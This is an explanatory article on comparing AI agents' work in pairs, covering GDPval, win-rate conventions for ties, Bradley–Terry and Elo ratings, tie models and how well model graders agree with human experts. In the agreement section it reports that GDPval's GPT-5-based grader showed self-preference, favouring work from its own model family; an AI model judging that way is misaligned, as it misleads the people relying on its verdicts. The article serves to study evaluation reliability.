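# Comparing AI agents' work in pairs: wins, ties and losses, and how reliable model graders are

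## How agents' work is compared in pairs

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two things side by side and decides which is better, or that neither is. Evaluators of AI use this method to measure the quality of work that has no single right answer. Much of that work now comes from agent systems, which are language models with tools and software that let them carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running code and saving files. A deliverable is the finished work that an agent or a person hands in, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The verdict of each comparison is a win, a tie or a loss for the system being tested. Evaluators combine verdicts into win rates and rankings, which AI companies quote when they launch new models.

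### From a request to a verdict

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, based on professional work. In one task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces in full, the worker acts as a touring band's audio technician and has to make a stage plot, a one-page drawing that shows staff at each venue where the musicians stand and what equipment they need. The band has five members. Two lead singers wear in-ear monitors but also want their voices in the floor loudspeakers, or wedges, in front of them. The drummer also sings, without an in-ear monitor, and needs a wedge at about ten o'clock. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The plot must be a landscape PDF, with icons for all this equipment and numbered lists of inputs and outputs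 along the top.

About two thirds of the tasks also involve reference files. In an example from the *GDPval* poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for handling reservations. The concierge gets one document with the steps and another with the screenshots to include.

The professional who writes a task also produces a deliverable for it. An agent system receives the same request and files and produces its own. An expert grader, a professional from the relevant occupation, then reviews the request, the reference files and both deliverables, which are not labeled as human or AI work. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders classify the AI's work as "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human's and write down their reasons.

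One verdict on one stage plot is weak evidence, since a system may produce a good plot on one attempt and a muddled one on the next, and graders' tastes differ. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which makes nine verdicts per task. If a system's stage plots earned four wins, one tie and four losses, it would have won or tied five of nine comparisons, or 56%. Those nine verdicts would count toward its total along with the verdicts from all the other tasks.

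### Why evaluators compare instead of marking

Some parts of the stage plot have right answers. A script could confirm that the file is a one-page PDF, and a careful reader could check that the wedge numbers run counterclockwise from stage right, as requested. But two plots can pass every such check even though one is much easier for a stagehand to read. No answer key could list all the acceptable drawings. Patwardhan and colleagues noted that their expert graders often considered structure, style, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness.

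Comparing two pieces of work is, at least in principle, easier for graders than marking each out of ten, because they only need to decide which they prefer. To give consistent marks, they would have to agree on what a seven means across stage plots, legal briefs and nursing care plans, and keep to that standard for months. Comparisons also have no fixed ceiling. On a test with an answer key, systems eventually get everything right, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. With win rates, as Patwardhan and colleagues pointed out, evaluators can continue comparing systems by replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

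The drawback is that a verdict doesn't show how much better the winner was. A stage plot that loses because its icons are a little plain counts the same as one that loses because it leaves out the drummer. The verdict also doesn't show whether either piece was fit to send to a venue. A drawing that beats a poor human one may still be unusable, and a tie may be between two excellent plots or two bad ones.

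In the 2026 conference version of *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked other experts to rate deliverables by the model GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% in the catastrophic group, which covered harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a false diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better. The win rate counts all of these as losses, though an employer would care a great deal whether the losing work was usable or dangerous.

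### GDPval's design and results

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. OpenAI's researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and selected the occupations in each that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the expert comparisons use this public set.

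The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and some take weeks, whereas most earlier benchmarks used short questions. They are still more clearly defined than most office work. The request contains the full context, and the system gets one attempt and can't ask the client questions or revise a draft. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse.

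Experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison. Each model received nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons, so grading one model took roughly a working year of expert time. The launch study covered seven models.

The best of the seven was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, whose deliverables won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. (The 2025 version of the paper calls this "just over half" of the tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected to "just under half" in the later version.) According to the experts' written reasons, Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions. Across the models, experts most often preferred the human's work because the system had not fully carried out the request.

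These results describe whole agent systems, not just the language models inside them. OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, and the researchers used Claude, Gemini and Grok through those products' own interfaces. In a separate experiment, they left the GPT-5 model unchanged but prompted it to convert its files to images and inspect them before handing them in. The share of runs in which the agent looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate against the professionals rose by five percentage points.

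The comparisons were also less blind than intended. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who noticed such habits could guess which deliverable came from an AI system, and the grader's opinion of AI could then affect the verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did not measure its effect, so it is unclear whether these clues helped or hurt the AI systems.

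The launch result no longer describes current systems. The 2026 poster already reported wins or ties of roughly 74% for the top model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the release on 23 April and called the GDPval score a record. OpenAI made both the benchmark and the top-scoring model.

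The 84.9% figure counts ties as well as wins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. The two can differ widely, since a system that tied every comparison would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Counting ties also raises the point of equality above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons end in ties, two equally good contestants each win 45% and each reach 55% wins or ties, so a score just above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a system has caught up with the professionals. At 84.9% this makes little difference to the conclusion, because the system lost only 15.1% of the comparisons.

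### The choice of opponent

GDPval compares AI systems' work with a human professional's, so its win rates make sense even to readers who know nothing about language models. They can understand what it means to match an accountant with 14 years' experience. However, professionals' work is expensive to obtain, and the benchmark has only one person's deliverable per task, which may be weak. The comparison also becomes less useful for telling systems apart as they improve. If two systems each beat the professional nine times in ten, it is hard to tell from the results which is better.

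Evaluators can instead compare every new system with one fixed baseline. This takes the least work, since each new system needs only one set of comparisons and the baseline's deliverables already exist, but the results depend heavily on the baseline. A system that works similarly to the baseline may tie with it often, and one that is strong where the baseline is weak may look better than it is. An initially strong baseline also soon becomes too easy to beat.

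Each system can also be compared with every other, as in a round-robin chess tournament. This compares close competitors directly, and the result doesn't depend on a single opponent. But the number of pairings grows fast, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. The results are also purely relative, so a system can rank first without anyone knowing whether its work would satisfy a client, and its rating can change when other systems are added. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranks systems on GDPval's tasks by comparing their deliverables with one another.

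OpenAI has moved in this direction in its own announcements. *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, lists ratings from the Artificial Analysis version of GDPval and no win rate against professionals, and the result tables in *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval entry. The company still uses the benchmark in its research. In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, its economists found that larger gains on GDPval go together with faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable models.

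### From psychology to model graders

Pairwise comparison is much older than AI. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to place items on a scale using many judgements of the form "this one more than that one", even for qualities that no instrument measures, such as the seriousness of crimes. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that many AI rankings now use. It gives each contestant a single strength and uses any two contestants' strengths to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

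Pairwise comparison came into language technology through machine translation. For about a decade from the late 2000s, the organisers of the annual WMT contests asked people to rank several systems' translations of the same sentence, often five at a time, and broke each ranking into pairs. A single ranking of five translations gave ten pairs.

Chatbots made the method more widely known in 2023. Researchers mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Visitors can also mark both answers as bad, which GDPval's three labels don't allow. The same group released MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and used the language model GPT-4 to judge the replies. AlpacaEval, developed at Stanford, used a language model to compare each system's answers to 805 instructions with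 those of one fixed baseline.

GPT-4 in MT-Bench was an early model grader, a language model that judges the quality of work. Papers also call this an "LLM judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Model graders are cheaper and faster than human graders, and this advantage grows with the length of the work. A visitor to Chatbot Arena can read two answers in a minute, but an expert grading GDPval has to open files, trace figures back to the reference material and check the result against a long request. Experts who graded a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues valued at $86 in wages.

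If every pair of twenty systems were compared once on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, graders would have to make 41,800 comparisons, or about twenty working years for one person at an hour each. A model grader can make the same comparisons without a panel of professionals, and can grade again when a new system appears a week later. OpenAI trained one for GDPval and released it as an experimental service, but considered it less reliable than the experts and did not use it to replace them.

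## Statistical theory: from wins, ties and losses to a ranking

Suppose two agent systems, A and B, complete the same 200 tasks, and a grader compares their work once per task. A wins 90, ties 50 and loses 60. Evaluators can turn these counts into a win rate, a test of whether A's lead could be due to chance, or a gap on a rating scale. For each, they have to decide how to count the 50 ties, and their choice changes the result.

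### Four percentages from one set of counts

A's success rate is 45%, 57.5%, 60% or 70%, depending on how evaluators treat ties. The last column below shows what two equally good systems would each score if a quarter of their comparisons ended in ties, as A's did.

| Convention | Calculation for A | A | B | Equal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 90 / 200 | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Half credit | (90 + 25) / 200 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
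| Ties dropped | 90 / 150 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Wins or ties | (90 + 50) / 200 | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |

The wins-only rate is useful to a client who already has B's work and wants to know how often A's would be better. The rate of wins or ties is useful to a client who prefers A for another reason, such as its price, and only needs A's work to be no worse than B's. OpenAI's headline GDPval results count wins or ties, and by that measure even B scores above 50% in this example.

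The half-credit win rate is the share of tasks on which a client would get A's work if they followed the grader's preference and tossed a coin after a tie. Dropping the ties gives the share of tasks A won among those where the grader preferred one side. Both conventions are easier to read because they put equal systems at 50%.

Half credit is common in research on rankings. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its formula for win rates, and so does *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound. The top system in *ORAV* won 170 comparisons against the runner-up, tied 37 and lost 120, for a half-credit rate of 57.6%. That is almost the same as A's rate, but the *ORAV* leader won 52% of its comparisons outright and A won 45%. Readers can't convert one convention into another without the number of ties, so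 evaluators should publish all three counts, as *ORAV* does.

Evaluators also need a rule for tasks on which a system produces no output. Suppose A crashed on ten more tasks. Its half-credit rate stays at 57.5% if evaluators leave those tasks out and falls to 54.8% if they count them as losses. *ORAV* leaves such tasks out of its ranking and separately reports how often each system delivered a video, which ranged from 94.5% to 100% of tasks.

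### Whether the lead could be luck

A different set of 200 tasks would have produced somewhat different counts. To estimate how different, evaluators can score each task 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A's 200 scores average 0.575, or 57.5%. Their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the average, is 0.426. Dividing this by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error of the average, 0.426/√200 = 0.030. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, from about 51.6% to 63.4%.

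The whole interval lies above 50%, so A is probably the better system on tasks like these, but its true rate could be anywhere from just above 50% to well above it. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so evaluators would need four times as many tasks, or 800, to make the interval half as wide. With the same mix of verdicts, GDPval's 220 public tasks would give a margin of 5.6 points either way.

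The interval also accounts only for random variation in which tasks were included. If the grader is biased toward A's formatting, adding tasks narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The sign test is a simpler check that ignores the ties and treats the other 150 comparisons as coin tosses. If the two systems were equally good, A should win about 75 of them, with a standard deviation of about 6, but it won 90. A fair coin gives a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 1.8% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

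The sign test and the half-credit interval nearly always agree, since both depend mainly on the difference between wins and losses. But the sign test ignores ties, so it doesn't measure how much the lead matters. With 5,000 ties instead of 50, its result would still be 1.8%, but A's half-credit rate would be 50.3%, and a client would rarely notice a difference between the systems.

### Repeated verdicts on the same task

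These calculations assume that verdicts are independent. But GDPval's graders gave nine verdicts per task, and verdicts on the same task tend to agree. If a request for a stage plot suits A, it probably suits A on every attempt, and several graders looking at the same drawing will tend to reach the same verdict.

In an extreme case, evaluators might ask a model grader for nine verdicts on each of the 200 pairs and get the same answer all nine times for any given pair. They would then have 1,800 verdicts, with 810 wins, 450 ties and 540 losses. The repeated verdicts add no information about A or B, but putting 1,800 into the formula in place of 200 shrinks the interval to between 55.5% and 59.5%, a third of its former width.

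Real repeats lie somewhere between identical and independent. When each task has k verdicts and the correlation between two verdicts on the same task is r, the verdicts are worth about as much as

total verdicts / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With nine verdicts per task and a correlation of 0.5, 1,800 verdicts are worth about 360. That is better than 200, because repeats average out some of the grader's inconsistency and the systems' good and bad days. They can't make up for a small set of tasks, though.

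Evaluators should therefore calculate intervals over tasks, not verdicts. One way is to average the verdicts within each task and apply the earlier formula to the 200 averages. Another is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the verdicts for each drawn task. It recalculates the win rate, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

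Rankings of several systems also have to account for related outcomes within a task, even without repeats. If A makes a terrible stage plot, it will probably lose to every opponent on that task. *ORAV* compared five systems in all ten possible pairs and got 3,280 usable outcomes from only 350 tasks. Its intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap rounds that each resample whole tasks.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) instead reduces the repeats to one verdict before any ranking. A model grader judged each of 13,952 pairs of arguments three times, and the majority verdict became the pair's label. This avoids counting the repeats as extra evidence, but it loses information because a 2–1 vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

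### The Bradley–Terry model

A win rate is enough to compare two systems. It can mislead when there are twenty, because a system that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 55% against strong ones. Most evaluators use the Bradley–Terry model to account for the strength of the opponents.

The model follows from one assumption about odds. Suppose for now that there are no ties. If A's odds of beating B are 3 to 2 and B's odds of beating a third system, C, are also 3 to 2, then A's odds of beating C are the two multiplied together, 9 to 4. When this holds for every trio of systems, each system needs only one number. Evaluators can choose any system as a reference, give it a strength of 1 and define every other system's strength as its odds of beating the reference. The odds that A beats C are then a/c, where a and c are the two strengths, and since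 one of them must win,

P(A beats C) = a / (a + c).

In practice evaluators start from the verdicts and work backwards to the strengths. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths under which the observed verdicts would have been most probable. With the ties left out, A has 90 wins and 60 losses against B. If p is A's chance of winning one comparison, the probability of that record is proportional to

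p⁹⁰ × (1 − p)⁶⁰.

The logarithm, 90 log p + 60 log(1 − p), is easier to maximise. Its slope is 90/p − 60/(1 − p), which reaches zero at p = 90/150 = 0.6. So a/(a + b) = 0.6, and A is 1.5 times as strong as B. The record is about 20 times as probable under this estimate as it is if the systems are equal.

With many systems, a computer multiplies the probabilities of all the verdicts and adjusts all the strengths together to make the product as large as possible. At the best fit, each system's predicted number of wins, totalled over the opponents it faced, equals its actual number of wins. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a system's estimate more than a win over a weak one. The procedure can also include other terms, such as an adjustment for answer style.

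Only the ratios between strengths matter, so doubling every strength changes no prediction. A chain of comparisons must connect all the systems, or separate groups can't be placed on one scale. A system that has won every comparison gets an infinite strength, because any finite value would make its record less probable. Hariri and colleagues recommend adding a mild prior assumption about plausible strengths in such cases, which keeps the estimates finite.

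### The Elo scale and Elo updating

Leaderboards rarely print strengths as ratios. They usually convert them to the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess in the late 1950s:

A's lead over B = 400 × log₁₀(a/b).

A strength ratio of 10 corresponds to a lead of 400 points, and a ratio of 1.5 to a lead of 70.4. A system that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 200 points about 76%. The zero point is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,300 means nothing by itself, and ratings from two leaderboards are not comparable unless someone has put them on a common scale.

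The name Elo also refers to a way of calculating ratings, and the two are easy to confuse. In Elo updating, evaluators process the verdicts one at a time. Before each comparison they use the current ratings to calculate A's expected score, and afterwards they apply

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

The actual score is 1, 0.5 or 0, and K controls how far one result moves the rating. With K at 32, if two systems start level and one wins, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, which puts them 32 points apart. A tie between them would then lower the leader's rating by about 1.5 points, because it scored 0.5 against an expected 0.546.

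Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, showed that each Elo update adjusts the ratings slightly to raise the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the latest result. A full Bradley–Terry fit finds the ratings that maximize the likelihood of all the results together. Elo's method suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, because earlier games gradually lose influence on the rating as new ones are played.

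Elo ratings depend on the order in which verdicts are processed, but they shouldn't when the AI systems are fixed versions, whose ability doesn't change between verdicts. With K at 32, A finishes about 520 points behind B if its 90 wins come first, then the ties and then the 60 losses, and about 600 points ahead if the order is reversed. These orders are extreme, but random shuffles of the 200 verdicts would still move the final lead by tens of points. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, avoided Elo updating for this reason. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a Bradley–Terry fit to its Elo ratings to make the ranking more stable.

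### Putting ties into the model

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls it poorly suited to evaluating language models for that reason. Evaluators can drop the ties, as in the fit above, which gives A a lead of 70.4 points. They can also count each tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 115 wins and 85 losses, a strength ratio of 115/85 = 1.35, and a lead of 52.5 points.

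Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed that a judge sees a difference in quality that varies from one comparison to the next, and names a winner only when the difference is larger than some threshold. With a threshold parameter t of at least 1, their formulas are

P(A wins) = a / (a + t × b)

P(B wins) = b / (b + t × a)

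and the rest of the probability goes to ties. When t is 1, ties disappear and only the Bradley–Terry model is left.

The formulas can be fitted to the example by hand. A wins 45% of the time, so a/(t × b) must equal 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. B wins 30% of the time, so t × a/b must equal 0.70/0.30, or 2.333. Multiplying the two equations eliminates t and gives (a/b)² = 1.909. A is therefore 1.38 times as strong as B, which is a lead of 56.2 points. The value of t is 1.69.

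In 1970 Roger Davidson took a different route. Davidson kept the rule that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equals the ratio of their strengths, and gave ties a weight that depends on both strengths together:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + d × √(a × b))

P(tie) = d × √(a × b) / (a + b + d × √(a × b))

Here d sets how common ties are. A's strength ratio is 90/60 = 1.5, so its lead is 70.4 points, the same as when ties are dropped. The tie parameter d is 50/√(90 × 60), or 0.68.

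Rao and Kupper's formulas and Davidson's both reproduce the record of 45% wins, 25% ties and 30% losses exactly, so the data from this one pair can't show which is right. The leads differ because a lead means something different in each model. With half credit, a lead of 52.5 points means an expected score of 57.5%. In Davidson's model, a lead of 70.4 points means winning 60% of the comparisons that have a winner.

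A's Rao–Kupper lead is 56.2 points, halfway between the results of two cruder methods. Counting every tie as a loss for A would put A 34.9 points behind, and counting every tie as a win would put A 147.2 points ahead.

Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that giving half credit for a tie implicitly assumes a model of how often ties occur. The half-credit ratings are the maximum-likelihood estimates for a model in which each comparison consists of two unseen games. A system that wins both games wins the comparison, and a 1–1 split is a tie. Equal systems would then tie half the time. For A and B, this model predicts 33% wins, 49% ties and 18% losses, which is far from the actual record. The expected score of 57.5% is still right, so half credit predicts scores well but is poor at predicting how often two systems tie. To correct this, Szczecinski and Djebbi proposed a version of Elo's rule with an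 adjustable frequency of ties.

The choice matters more as ties become more common. Suppose the evaluators add 300 tasks that all end in ties, so that A has 90 wins, 350 ties and 60 losses.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead with 50 ties | A's lead with 350 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 52.5 | 20.9 |
| Rao–Kupper | 56.2 | 41.4 |
| Davidson | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| Ties dropped | 70.4 | 70.4 |

Whether A's lead should shrink depends on the new tasks. If they only involved renaming a file, both systems did them perfectly and A's lead on real work is unchanged. If they required demanding reports and a careful grader couldn't tell the results apart, A and B are closer than the first 200 tasks suggested.

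### What a tie means

Edwards (2025) argues in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* that ties are evidence that two players are closely matched. In chess, a score of 15 wins to 4 suggests a large gap between two players. The gap seems smaller if they also drew many games before each win, since most of the time neither could beat the other. Edwards takes up an objection that the statistician H. A. David raised to Davidson's model, in which draws have no effect on the estimated gap between two players who have met only each other.

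Edwards compares two records that give the same score, 48 to 24, when a draw counts as half a win. In one, a player wins 48 games and loses 24. In the other, the player wins 32, draws 32 and loses 8. Davidson's model estimates that the player is twice as strong as the opponent in the first case (120 Elo points ahead) and four times as strong in the second (241 points ahead). Edwards proposes estimating the strengths first, without letting the frequency of draws influence them, and then estimating how often players draw. The result is consistent with counting a draw as half a win.

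Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that for language models a tie mostly reflects the question. If a user asks for the capital of France, both systems will get it right, and the user won't learn which is better. The researchers tested this on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text chatbots, 30,000 on models that read images, and 24,000 on agents that search the web. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes.

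They went through the votes in order of time, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They repeated this without updating after draws, while still predicting them. Skipping those updates slightly improved the predictions under all four rating methods they tried. The average relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry and less for the other two. On the web-search agents, the accuracy of Bradley–Terry rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from using less data.

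Tang and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions with the lowest difficulty rating and 35% more likely on those with the lowest subjectivity rating. The gap between the two systems' ratings had almost no effect on how common draws were, except in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, where draws were 4–11% less common.

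This is good evidence that easy questions produce ties, but weaker evidence that ties are unrelated to how close the systems' ratings are, because the standard models also predict that ties decline only slowly as the rating gap grows. With the tie parameter from the example, Davidson's formula gives 25% ties between equal systems, 23% when they are 200 points apart and 16% at 400 points. It would therefore also predict a fairly flat pattern across most of Chatbot Arena. The improvement of about one percentage point in accuracy suggests that updating ratings after draws does some harm, but not much.

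In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared 30 variants of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. They used 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 systems, of which 20.4% were ties. The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas, with one tie parameter for all systems, predicted ties badly. When the researchers gave each system ten tie parameters of its own, the typical error in the number of ties between two systems fell from about 104 to 23 under Rao–Kupper. On held-out votes, it fell from 67 to 32. With twenty parameters per system, the error on held-out votes rose to 66, a sign that the model had started to fit noise.

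Some pairs of systems tie more often than others for reasons their strengths don't explain. Perhaps two systems from the same company give similar answers, or one system's users ask easier questions. A single threshold or tie parameter doesn't capture this variation.

On some benchmarks, ties follow directly from task results. Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 models on olympiad mathematics problems by counting a win when one model solved a problem and the other failed, and a tie when both succeeded or both failed. A problem that is far too hard therefore produces as many ties as one that is far too easy. Ties between long deliverables can have other causes. Some evaluators record a tie when a grader's verdict changes after an order swap, which means judging the same pair again in reverse order. Stricter grading instructions can also produce more ties.

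The dispute affects the size of the gaps between systems much more than their order. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from their 30 variants using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, and found values between 0.96 and 1. At 0.96, two rankings of 129 systems agree on 98% of pairs and put about 165 pairs in the opposite order, mostly in the lower part of the table. The top systems kept their places under every variant they charted.

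Levtsov and Ustalov found more problems when ties were very frequent. They compared nine programs that detect toxic comments and rounded the programs' outputs to yes or no, after which 88% of the comparisons were ties. When they counted each tie as half a win for each program, the fitted strengths of the best and worst programs differed by only about 55 Elo points, although the programs' accuracy ranged from 75% to 90%. The ranking by strength still had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by accuracy, but Levtsov and Ustalov warned that rankings need many more comparisons to become stable when most comparisons end in ties.

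They also simulated ties among text-generating systems by turning comparisons into ties at random. The correlation with the reference ranking was still about 0.8 when half of the comparisons were ties. Random ties only remove information. The simulation did not cover ties that occur more often in one system's strong subjects, which could also change the order.

The most direct check on current systems is in *ORAV* (September 2026), which ranked five video generators in 12 ways. These combined two sets of tasks (all tasks, or only those on which every system delivered a video), two treatments of conflicts between the two presentation orders (counted as ties or left out), and three models (Davidson's, Rao and Kupper's, and Bradley–Terry with half credit). The order of the five systems was the same all 12 times, and it did not change when missing videos were counted as losses.

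This is reassuring for benchmarks of the same kind, but the test was easy. Only 209 of the 3,280 outcomes in the main ranking (about 6%) were ties, so the way they were treated could make little difference. Some of the agreement was also mathematically necessary. Edwards explains that Davidson's model always ranks systems in the order of their half-credit scores when all pairs have met equally often, and *ORAV*'s pairs had nearly equal numbers of comparisons, between 324 and 331 each. The same agreement isn't guaranteed on a public leaderboard where new systems have met only a few opponents.

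For A and B, the lead ranges from 52.5 to 70.4 Elo points depending on how ties are treated. Converting the 95% interval for the half-credit rate into Elo points gives a range of 11 to 96. With 200 tasks and a quarter of them tied, chance in which tasks were selected therefore matters more than the choice of formula. But on a leaderboard with hundreds of thousands of votes, the interval may be only a few points wide, and the treatment of ties can move a gap by more than that.

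### Strengths on a single line

All these models assume that one number can describe each system, and that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. Ameli and colleagues call this assumption linear stochastic transitivity. It implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and by a wider margin than in either of the other two pairs.

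Real systems may not fit on a single scale of strength. Suppose that A beats B in 90 of 150 decided comparisons and B beats C in 90 of 150, but A and C split theirs evenly, perhaps because C is good at the kind of work that A does badly. A Bradley–Terry fit has to place all three on one scale. It gives A a 53% chance of beating B and a 57% chance of beating C, but A actually won 60% and 50% of those comparisons. The resulting ranking doesn't show that both of these predictions are off by seven points.

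*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* points out that Davidson's model, despite its tie parameter, forces inconsistent preferences into a single order just as Bradley–Terry does, which may make the ranking unstable or distorted. Ameli and colleagues loosened the assumption by letting systems' performances be correlated, and this changed their rankings more than the choice of tie parameters did. Evaluators can test the assumption directly by checking the verdicts for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

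## Agreement studies: model graders against human experts

The calculations above take the verdicts as given. When a language model gives the verdicts, evaluators also need to know whether it judges as an expert would. To test this in an agreement study, researchers give the same pairs of deliverables to human experts and a model grader, then count how often their verdicts match. They usually have several experts judge the same pair, so they can compare how often the model agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree with each other.

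The percentage of agreement depends on how researchers treat ties, which pairs they leave out and whether they adjust for agreement by chance. These choices often affect the percentage more than differences between graders do.

### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues tested a grader on the kind of work agents hand in. They built it on GPT-5 and had it make the same comparisons as the experts. They coded a win for the AI's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The agreement on one deliverable is then

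1 − |expert's score − grader's score|.

Identical verdicts count as 1, a win against a loss counts as 0, and a tie against either counts as one half. The researchers averaged these scores over all deliverables and calculated agreement between experts the same way.

Over three rounds of grading, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time by this measure, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader did worse on work from the more capable OpenAI models, which is a problem for a company that wants to use it on its own new models. Patwardhan and colleagues link the weaker performance to self-preference, the tendency to favour work by the grader's own model family.

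Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest systems. The researchers say this is because weak work is easier to tell from a professional's and seldom wins. That also makes the verdicts easy to guess. If a system won 10% of its comparisons, tied 5% and lost 85%, a grader that always chose the human's work without opening a file would score 87.5%.

The 65.7% also leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably. It has no internet access, so it can't check tasks such as finding and downloading music. It can only run Python code, which ruled out three software tasks. It handles sounds other than speech poorly, and it displays some documents differently because it lacks the right fonts. Patwardhan and colleagues also dropped individual cases in which the grader crashed or returned no valid score. An evaluator who needs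 a verdict on every task might count the 12 excluded tasks as complete disagreement, which would lower the figure to about 62%.

### How much agreement comes from chance

A grader could get part of a 65.7% score without any skill. To see how much, suppose that experts gave 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses. These shares are illustrative, and the real ones differ from system to system.

A guesser that ignores the work and draws its verdicts at random in the same proportions would score 51%. Its verdict would be a win where the expert's was a loss, or the reverse, in 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of cases, which puts the two a full point apart. In another 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, exactly one of the two verdicts would be a tie, which puts them half a point apart. The average distance is therefore 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49. A grader that always gives a tie scores higher, at 55%, because it is never more than half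 a point away from the expert. A grader that always gives a loss also scores 55%.

Chance-corrected agreement measures how far a grader gets from the guesser's score towards a perfect one:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The best-known version of this correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. With the illustrative shares, GDPval's grader would have a kappa of (0.657 − 0.51) / 0.49 = 0.30 with the experts, who would have 0.40 with each other. The raw scores differ by only five points, but the grader's kappa is a quarter lower than the experts'.

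Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because their verdicts have an order, with a tie between a win and a loss. The usual form of kappa ignores this order, but a weighted form, published by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses, such as a tie graded as a win. The calculation above uses the weighted form, and OpenAI could have used it to report a chance-corrected figure.

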